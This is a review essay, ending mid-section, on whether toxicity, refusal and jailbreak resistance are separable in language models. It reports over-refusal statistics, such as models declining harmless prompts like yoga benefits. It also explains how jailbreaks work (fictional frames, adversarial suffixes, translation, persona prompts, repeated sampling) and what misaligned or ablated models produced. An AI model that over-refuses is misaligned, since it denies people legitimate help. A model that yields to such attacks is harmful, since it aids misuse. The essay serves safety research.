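# Whether toxicity reduction, harm refusal and jailbreak resistance are separable properties of language models

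## What the three targets are and what it would mean to separate them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It learns to do this from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. With only this initial training, it will continue an insult or instructions for burglary as readily as a recipe. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them further, and much of that further training is called safety training.

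Toxicity reduction means lowering how often a model produces insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene language, whatever the request. Harm refusal means declining a plainly worded request when fulfilling it would help someone do harm. Jailbreak resistance means still withholding harmful help when someone disguises the request or designs the prompt to defeat refusal. Researchers disagree about whether these are one property, three properties, or linked parts of one process.

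The field's vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to see. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving safety and noted that safety has no unifying definition. Many of the early datasets gave models a sentence to finish, while most later ones use questions and instructions, and 13 datasets from August 2023 onwards are designed to elicit unsafe answers from models already trained for safety. Papers also use terms for one target to describe another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses "toxic prompts" to mean harmful requests, which would include a polite request for malware.

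### Toxicity reduction

The standard test comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and kept the first half as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and a classifier gives every continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The headline number, expected maximum toxicity, keeps only the worst continuation for each prompt and averages those worst scores over all prompts. In the notation of *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), lightly adapted:

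EMT = (1/|P|) · Σₚ maxᵢ t(cₚᵢ)

Here P is the set of prompts, cₚᵢ is the i-th continuation of prompt p, and t is the classifier's score. The measure uses the maximum because abusive continuations are rare and an average would hide them. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.084 and the maximum is 0.9. The result depends on how many continuations one draws, so results from 10 and 25 samples are not comparable. A companion measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic ones, and half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

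The classifier behind these scores is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It detects comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition doesn't cover whether a text would help someone commit a crime. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) complains that some researchers have framed their questions in terms of model safety in general and then answered them with the toxicity score.

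Jigsaw has also retrained the Perspective API without version numbers, and rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring old outputs changed how models ranked on expected maximum toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can repeat the older measurements.

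### Harm refusal, and the error on the other side

The usual measure of harm refusal is the refusal rate, which is the share of plainly worded harmful requests on a fixed list that the model declines. Deciding what counts as declining takes some care. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 harmful instructions and two scores. The refusal score is based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score on whether a second model finds harmful content in the reply. The two scores can differ, since a rambling reply may contain neither a stock phrase nor harmful content. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells human raters to count a reply as a refusal even if it looks helpful, when it holds back the core of what the user asked for.

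A model that declines every request refuses all the harmful ones but is useless. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For example, "kill a Python process" is safe, and its contrast is "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused another 2%. An early Mistral model with no safety instructions refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones.

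The XSTest team attributes refusals of harmless prompts to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models react to particular words more than to what the user is asking. The team tested models from 2023, but later models still have the problem, and newer tests are larger. OR-Bench, which *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on, has 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

Refusal rate and over-refusal rate need to be interpreted together, like a medical test's detection rate and false-alarm rate. On its own, a rise in refusals could mean that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only that it has become more likely to decline requests in general.

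### Jailbreak resistance

A jailbreak starts from a harmful request that the model would be expected to decline and changes something about it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this as a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt τ(P). The change might be a fictional frame, an encoding, or a string of characters that an automated search has found. Some attacks leave the prompt alone and alter the model's settings. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (2024) defines it, for N test prompts xᵢ that aim at a behaviour y, as

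ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. What the judge should count is less settled than the formula suggests. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, separate two questions, whether the model did what the request asked and whether its answer could cause harm, and automated judges weigh them differently.

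The same model can produce harmful answers at very different rates under plain requests and under attacks. Arditi and colleagues compared the two using HarmBench's requests. The numbers below are the percentages of requests that drew a harmful answer, using each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Plain request | Human-written jailbreaks | Automated search, fitted to each request |
|---|---|---|---|
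| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 83.5 |

The Llama models seem to refuse nearly all harmful requests that are stated plainly, but a strong enough attack still succeeds about a third of the time. A model's jailbreak resistance can therefore only be described by the success rate of a particular attack with a particular number of tries.

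The chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. This is 0.98 for p = 0.01 and K = 392, the number of samples one published attack used. An earlier evaluation had reported that Llama 2 7B answered 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same requests, undisguised, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83%. (The two evaluations did not use identical judges, and the researchers point out that some of the requests are fairly innocent.) Because the requests were undisguised, these successes are failures of harm refusal by the definitions above, but they would be hard to tell from successful jailbreaks in a paper that reported only the best of 50 tries.

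### Where the targets come apart, and where they cannot

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get into a neighbour's bank account. Here are three invented ways it might go.

- The assistant replies: "Certainly, and thank you for explaining the situation so clearly. Here is how to go about it," and then gives working instructions. A toxicity classifier finds nothing wrong. Harm refusal has failed completely.
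- The assistant replies: "No. You're a pathetic little thief and I hope they catch you." It has withheld the help, and the reply is toxic.
- The assistant replies: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The same person recasts the request as a scene in a novel, and the assistant supplies the instructions in a character's mouth. It passes on toxicity both times and on harm refusal the first time, and it has no resistance to this kind of disguise.

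Real outputs show the same pattern. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a jailbroken model swears and says it will gladly help, but provides nothing useful. Two existing automated graders counted this as a full jailbreak, while a grader that measures how useful the answer would be to the attacker gave it a score of zero.

Toxicity and harmful help overlap in one class of requests, those for toxic text. If a user asks for a hateful leaflet, the leaflet is both the harmful help and the toxic language, so a refusal improves both scores. Hate and harassment make up one of the six categories in the StrongREJECT test set. A study that uses many such requests will find toxicity and harm refusal more closely related than a study that asks about malware.

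Jailbreak resistance presupposes that the model withholds something when asked directly. The unguarded Mistral model in the XSTest experiment complied with unsafe requests when asked directly, so there was nothing for a jailbreak to overcome. Toxicity and refusal don't depend on each other in this way, since a model can be toxic or polite whether it refuses every request or none.

Chouldechova and colleagues count an unchanged prompt as a special case of a transformed one, so an attacker who can choose the best version of each request will succeed at least as often as someone who sends only plain requests. If a model answers 10% of plain harmful requests, the best attack on it succeeds at least 10% of the time. Some of the correlation between refusal rates and attack success rates therefore follows from the definitions, and explaining that part doesn't require a shared mechanism.

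Withholding is also slightly broader than refusing. A small model may fail to give dangerous help because it does not know the answer. Souly and colleagues allow for this by multiplying willingness by quality:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. An incompetent answer scores near zero, the same as a refusal. A low score therefore means that the attacker got nothing useful, but it doesn't distinguish a model that resisted the attack from one that lacked the knowledge.

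### How developers train models and how researchers look inside them

Language models first learn from raw text, a stage called pretraining. The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example conversations with good replies and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns those replies a higher probability. If the examples include polite refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to refuse politely.

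Preference training works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the main model to write replies that the reward model rates highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons and skips the reward model. For a prompt with a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, it minimises

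−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. In words, the loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

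A single comparison can teach a model several things. A rater who prefers a courteous refusal to a crude, compliant answer rewards both low toxicity and harm refusal. If both scores then improve, we cannot tell from that alone whether the model learned one thing or two.

Researchers who want to know that have to look at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running list of thousands of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its own output to it. A direction is a line in the space of such lists that tracks some concept or behaviour. Difference-in-means, the method that Arditi and colleagues use, is about the simplest way to find one. Take two groups of prompts, for example angry and calm ones,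 record the activations at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation for the first group and ν for the second.

Steering adds the direction r to the activations while the model runs (x becomes x + r), which tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, ablation changes x to x − r̂(r̂ᵀx). For example, if x = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0), then r̂ = (1, 0), so steering gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues found a direction, now generally called the refusal direction, that passes both tests for refusal.

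Researchers can also ablate parameters instead of directions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a small group of parameters to zero and see which abilities the model loses, which they compare to studying brain lesions. They note that losing a behaviour shows the parameters were necessary for it, but they were not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those parameters collapses.

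### Four senses of "separable"

With this in hand, the claim that two targets are separable can mean four things.

Two targets are separable in behaviour if the same answer, or the same model, can do well on one and badly on the other. The invented replies above show that this is possible in principle. Targets are separable in mechanism if different parts of the model's internals produce the two behaviours, and separable in training if developers can move one score without moving the other. They are separable across models if a model's rank on one target does not help predict its rank on the other. If the ranks do go together, researchers may infer a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that would explain why scores rise and fall together across models.

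People on different sides of the argument often rely on different kinds of evidence, and showing that behaviours are separable in one sense does not show that they are separable in another. Training could move two behaviours with entirely separate mechanisms because the rater's single click rewarded both. Their scores could also correlate across models, because a company with a large safety budget tends to spend it on everything. A shared mechanism can also fail to show up in the scores. The three Llama 2 models in the table above all score between 0.0% and 0.5% on plain requests, so differences in plain refusal can hardly predict anything about them, even if refusing plain requests and withstanding attacks rely on the same mechanism.

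The senses of "separable" also interact over time, because training builds the mechanism inside the model. Orgad and colleagues tested at successive stages of training whether they could damage the ability of one open model, OLMo 3 7B, to write harmful answers without damaging much else. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the separation they saw depended mostly on refusal and disappeared once they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, they could impair harmful generation itself. A finished assistant may therefore have internal separation that the same model lacked at an earlier stage of training.

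### Double dissociation

The strongest common form of evidence that A and B have separate mechanisms is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes A but not B and another changes B but not A. The idea comes from neuropsychology, where damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. Either finding alone would be a single dissociation, which might only show that one task is more demanding and so is affected first by any damage. This can't explain both findings, because speaking would have to be both more and less demanding than understanding.

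Schmidt and Biafora (2023) formalize the logic of dissociation for experiments on perception in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. They define a double dissociation as one measure rising while another falls, and prove that two such measures cannot both be monotonic functions of one underlying quantity.

A similar argument applies to the version with two ablations. Suppose that one hidden quantity s determines both A and B, and that neither ever falls when s rises. Ablation 1 lowers only A and ablation 2 lowers only B, so both must have lowered s. Whichever ablation lowered s further should have lowered both scores at least as much as the other did, but neither ablation lowered both scores. So there is no such s.

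*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence, from one model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, that even refusal is not driven by one quantity. At baseline the model refused every harmful request and every self-reference prompt in the test. Ablating one set of 250 internal features cut refusal of the harmful requests to 55% but left refusal of the self-reference prompts at 100%. Ablating a different 250 cut refusal of the self-reference prompts to 35% and left refusal of the harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features changed nothing.

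The same experiment shows how much such a result depends on the measure. The 35% comes from counting refusal phrases. A language model acting as judge separated formal refusals from softer deflections. By its count, the second ablation lowered formal refusals on the self-reference prompts from 65% to 40% but raised deflections from 35% to 50%. What the model disclosed barely changed, so the ablation affected how the model declined much more than whether it declined.

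*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes a long dispute over whether the inference works only if one already assumes that the mind consists of modules, self-contained parts with their own jobs. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a literature on artificial neural networks in which double dissociations arise in distributed systems that have no separate components in any strong sense. The same concern applies to language models, which are also artificial neural networks. A double dissociation between toxicity and refusal, for example, would be good evidence against a single quantity driving both, but the two could still share most of their mechanisms.

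## The view that one disposition lies behind all three

The simplest account of the three targets is that safety training gives a model one general disposition against doing harm, which produces civil language, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers rarely state this view so plainly. Support for it comes from two lines of research on model internals, one on refusal and one on character, and from the older practice of collecting training data for all three targets under one label.

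### The harmlessness label

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their notes on "harmless" begin by saying that the assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory. It should also politely refuse to aid a dangerous act, and ideally it should recognise disguised attempts to get such help. The notes therefore cover toxicity reduction, harm refusal and jailbreak resistance in three consecutive sentences, all as part of being "harmless".

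The same team got assistant-like behaviour out of a model with only its initial training by prompting it with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which the team attributed to the "personality" that the conversations conveyed. This was an informal observation about 2021 models, but it is what one would expect if a single disposition produced different kinds of good conduct.

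A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a dataset built around the label. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses, either by asking for help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or by getting it to use toxic language. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. The first batch held 42,000 such comparisons, and it presumably also includes some jailbreak attempts, since the workers were trying to trick the model.

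These comparisons do not record whether a worker objected to an insult or to a plan for a robbery, so a reward model trained on them puts both on one scale. Models could therefore learn a single broad disposition, but the training did not require it.

### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for a single internal quantity is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues looked for it in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had used preference training and others only supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

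For each model, the researchers applied difference-in-means to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at the few token positions between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. They tested each resulting candidate direction on another 32 instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

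The main tests used new requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, had declined to write a defamatory article about a president's supposed heroin addiction but wrote one under ablation. Adding the direction made the models refuse 100 harmless requests that they normally answer. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

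The yoga reply is a little odd if the direction only means "decline". The model gave a reason, and the reason was harm. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their name for the direction describes what it does, and that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead. (Later researchers separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.)

Ablation had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues explain this drop by noting that TruthfulQA includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which a model may well be inclined to refuse. Someone who believes in a single disposition might instead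 take the drop as a sign that honesty and refusal are linked.

One result in the same paper fits the single-direction account badly. After the researchers removed the direction, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 62.9% without it. For Qwen 72B, the two figures were 78.0% and 79.2%. So something other than this direction could still produce refusals in the Llama 2 models.

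### How a jailbreak acts on the same direction

If jailbreak resistance is the same property as harm refusal, a successful jailbreak should work by lowering the quantity that makes the model refuse. Arditi and colleagues tested this on one kind of attack, the adversarial suffix, which is a string of mostly meaningless characters that the attacker adds to the end of a request.

They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refuses. They gave it each instruction unchanged, with an adversarial suffix that stops it from refusing, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controls for the effect of adding any text at all. They then measured how closely the activation at the final token aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to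 about the level of harmless instructions.

They also traced how this happens. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally take information from the tokens of the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix is present, they take it from the suffix instead, so the harmful content contributes much less to the refusal direction.

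This result ties two of the three targets to one measurable quantity, which a correlation between scores could not do. But it rests on one suffix and one small model, and it leaves open whether a fictional frame or a persuasive story works in the same way.

Translation is a second case, a mild disguise that sometimes gets a harmful request past a model that refuses it in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and tested 572 harmful ones in each. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

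The interventions suggest that refusal relies on a direction shared across languages, rather than on a separate habit for each language, some of them badly learned. When the team ablated the refusal direction taken from English prompts, compliance rose substantially in all the languages. Ablating directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect, and compliance approached or passed 90% across languages in the three models tested this way. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, ablating the English direction raised this to 87%.

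The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, but in many non-English languages the models' activations separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly. So the models seem to have one refusal mechanism that poorly covered languages trigger too weakly. This supports the single-disposition view as far as it concerns refusal. It also places the weakness before refusal, at the step where the model has to recognise the request as harmful.

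### The toxic persona feature

None of this involves toxic language. The evidence that does comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow bad task. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied this behaviour at OpenAI, mostly in the company's GPT-4o.

They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction in the space of activations. Theirs had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any one token. They trained the autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o as it was before any assistant training.

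They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on nine datasets of insecure code or plainly bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and steered the model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they define as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. The strongest of the ten had ranked tenth for increased activity, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

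The researchers based the name on three observations. In ordinary web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured German airmen joking about buildings they had fired on. In records of real chats, it is most active on jailbreak prompts, on the answers that successful jailbreaks produced, and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. When the researchers add the feature's direction to the unmodified GPT-4o, the model answers like a comically evil villain. Asked to design a religion, it describes one built on controlling other people, and it insults the followers.

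The feature responds more strongly to persona jailbreaks, which instruct the assistant to take on a rule-breaking character, than to other jailbreaks. The team collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts, had another model pick out the persona jailbreaks, and compared these with the remaining jailbreaks and with 15,000 harmless prompts. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the feature more strongly than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another type 93% of the time. For example, a request disguised as historical research activates it much less.

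Steering GPT-4o towards the feature makes it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned versions away from it suppresses their misalignment. Supporters of the single-disposition view can therefore explain all three properties by the assistant's character. On this account, a model learns many characters from its training text, including abusive ones, and safety training settles it into a decent one who doesn't insult people or help them rob banks. A persona jailbreak pulls the model towards an abusive character, which weakens both kinds of restraint together.

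The feature is narrower than this view requires. It is specific to one family of jailbreaks. Steering with it increases recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, although steering with a different feature, for sarcasm and satire, does increase factual errors. Most of the other nine features also relate to sarcasm or fiction. The misalignment score comes from questions such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world, so it is neither a refusal rate on harmful requests nor a toxicity score.

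### The replication in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They improved the comparison by setting each model trained on bad answers against a version trained on good answers from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out.

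Most of the features that changed were unrelated to safety. Among the safety-related ones, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's own identity became less active. This is the closest the persona research comes to showing a direct link with refusal, because the same bad training produced both changes.

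The steering results varied more between models. For each model, the table lists the strongest single feature, the share of misaligned answers it produced while the model stayed coherent, and the highest share that fine-tuning on bad data produced.

| Model | Strongest feature | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
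| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

The Gemma 3 feature looks very similar to OpenAI's. It responds to jailbreak attempts that try to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself, and also to dark fiction. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for texts that activate it, the clearest pattern among the top results was villainous characters. In the other three models, the strongest feature was something else, and the three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompts.

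About 20% of the 126 features that the team picked as promising caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features from the same ranking almost never did. Strengthening some of the suppressed features also repaired the models. In Llama after bad medical training, strengthening a feature for the assistant's claims about its role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it when subtracted, as they should have if a single direction controlled both good and bad conduct. The replication supports a link between villainous characters and jailbreaks, but it makes a single "toxic persona" in every model look unlikely.

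### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of a single refusal direction more directly in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if ablating it removed refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. They found many such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

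The directions form what they call concept cones. Suppose that b₁, …, bₙ are directions at right angles to one another. The cone is the set of all their combinations with non-negative weights,

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

and each r in it controls refusal. The weights can't be negative because subtracting one of the directions would work against the others.

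A right angle between two directions doesn't show that they are separate mechanisms, since ablating one in an early layer can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence, under which intervening on either direction leaves the other unchanged across layers. They still found several refusal directions that satisfy it, and they conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Ablating their directions also lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less, on average, than ablating directions found with a cruder method. Part of the original drop therefore came from that method, which weakens the argument that refusal and honesty have a common source.

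Other researchers have found differences between types of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. Some categories concern safety, such as requests for hate speech or for help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, are beyond the model's abilities, or treat it as a human being, and one consists of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, but several pairs were close to 0. The safety categories clustered together, away from the requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

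*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that, in the same model, the feature sets behind content refusals and self-reference refusals also act at different depths. Ablating the self-reference set has an effect at layer 9 of 42 and about as strong an effect at later layers. Ablating the content set has almost no effect at layer 9, but an effect appears at layer 20. Ablating this set at layer 31 also changes the wording, from "I cannot provide" to impersonal warnings that the request is dangerous.

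### One control, many reasons

Joad and colleagues also report a finding that partly supports the single-disposition view after all. They steered three models along each of the 11 directions and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each set. For five of the directions, the table shows the percentages of harmful prompts (first) and harmless prompts (second) that the models refused after steering.

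| Direction taken from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests for help with crime | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

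Whichever direction Joad and colleagues used, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The main exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which had little effect in Llama and none in Qwen. The figures in the table are weak evidence on their own, because all directions must look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. But the team also steered at lower strengths and reports the same trade-off there. The choice of direction did change how the model refused. The direction for humanising requests made it stress that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests made it say tersely that it didn't understand.

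They explain this with a sparse autoencoder. A small core of features is involved in refusals of all kinds, and a long tail of others is specific to particular topics or styles. Each of the 11 directions is a different mixture of features that includes the core.

Their ablation results agree only roughly. Removing a direction computed from prompts of all 11 categories together eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model, which fits a shared core. But in Gemma, removing a direction computed from a single category never eliminated more than 14%. That is hard to reconcile with their own report that ablating a safety-derived direction makes safety refusals collapse, or with what Arditi and colleagues found in an earlier Gemma. The evidence from steering is stronger.

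Several independent directions can behave like one control if the model responds to their sum. Suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to more than 1.5. A harmful request sets both to 1, so the total is 2 and the model refuses. Ablating either signal lowers the total to 1, and the model complies. A harmless request sets both to 0, and adding 2 units of either signal makes the model refuse. Each signal therefore passes the tests for "the" refusal direction, though the two may respond to quite different things.

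The evidence therefore supports much of what the single-disposition view claims about refusal. Whether a model declines seems to depend on something close to one quantity, which requests for hate speech and requests for help with crime affect in the same way. But the view is wrong that this quantity is a disposition against harm. Such a disposition would let a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and turning up the shared control doesn't improve that ability, since total accuracy in the table stays near its starting value of 50%. The control also responds to requests that are merely confusing.

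Even the claim that refusal depends on one quantity has limits. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that for refusals outside the safety context, combining up to five directions still doesn't capture the whole behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 3B. Most of the evidence also comes from models that answer without first writing out a chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that in reasoning models, which do write one, the chain of thought partly determines whether the model refuses. Steering the activations towards compliance works less well when the chain of thought is held fixed, and a compliant chain of thought taken from a steered run still influences the answer after the steering has stopped. Since the strongest current models reason in this way, the original result probably overstates how simple refusal is in them.

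The case is weakest for toxic language. The hate-speech direction in the table concerns requests for hateful text, so it isn't evidence about whether a model is rude when answering harmless questions. Only the persona features connect refusal with the model's own tone. A model that adopts an abusive character also tends to give harmful help, but losing refusal doesn't seem to make a model abusive. Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggest that a model keeps its usual personality after ablation.

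An internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request is a more ambiguous case. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, without the broad malice of the emergently misaligned models. But about half of those answers recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems, and most of the rest were reckless instructions or lists of insults that nobody had asked for. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think the training to comply probably affected the model's behavior beyond its purpose. Defenders of the single-disposition view can fairly cite those insults as evidence.

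### What the view predicts about training

If one quantity s underlies all three targets, training can only change them by changing s. Teaching a model to avoid abusive language should then make it refuse more harmful requests and withstand more jailbreaks. Teaching it to refuse should make its language less toxic, and training it against jailbreaks should make it both less toxic and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Damage should spread in the same way, so training a model to be abusive should also make it easier to misuse.

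The prediction covers the direction of change but not its size. A model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has little room to improve, so an unchanged refusal rate would not count against the view. A clear fall in toxicity alongside a clear rise in attack success would count against it, provided the attacks and scoring stayed the same.

The two lines of evidence also lead to somewhat different predictions. If the shared quantity is the refusal control, refusal, jailbreak resistance and over-refusal should rise and fall together, while toxicity on ordinary prompts need not change. If it is the assistant's character, toxicity should change too, but over-refusal need not rise, since a decent character has no reason to refuse harmless requests.

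## The view that they are separate: how toxicity reduction works inside a model

The evidence for a single disposition is weakest for toxic language, so the opposing view is easiest to defend there. On that view, avoiding abusive language and refusing harmful requests are separate behaviors that depend on different parts of the model. The main evidence for it comes from researchers who trained models to be less toxic and then examined what had changed inside them.

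Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 355 million parameters. The model only continues text and was not trained as an assistant, so it was never trained to refuse requests.

### Finding toxicity in the activations

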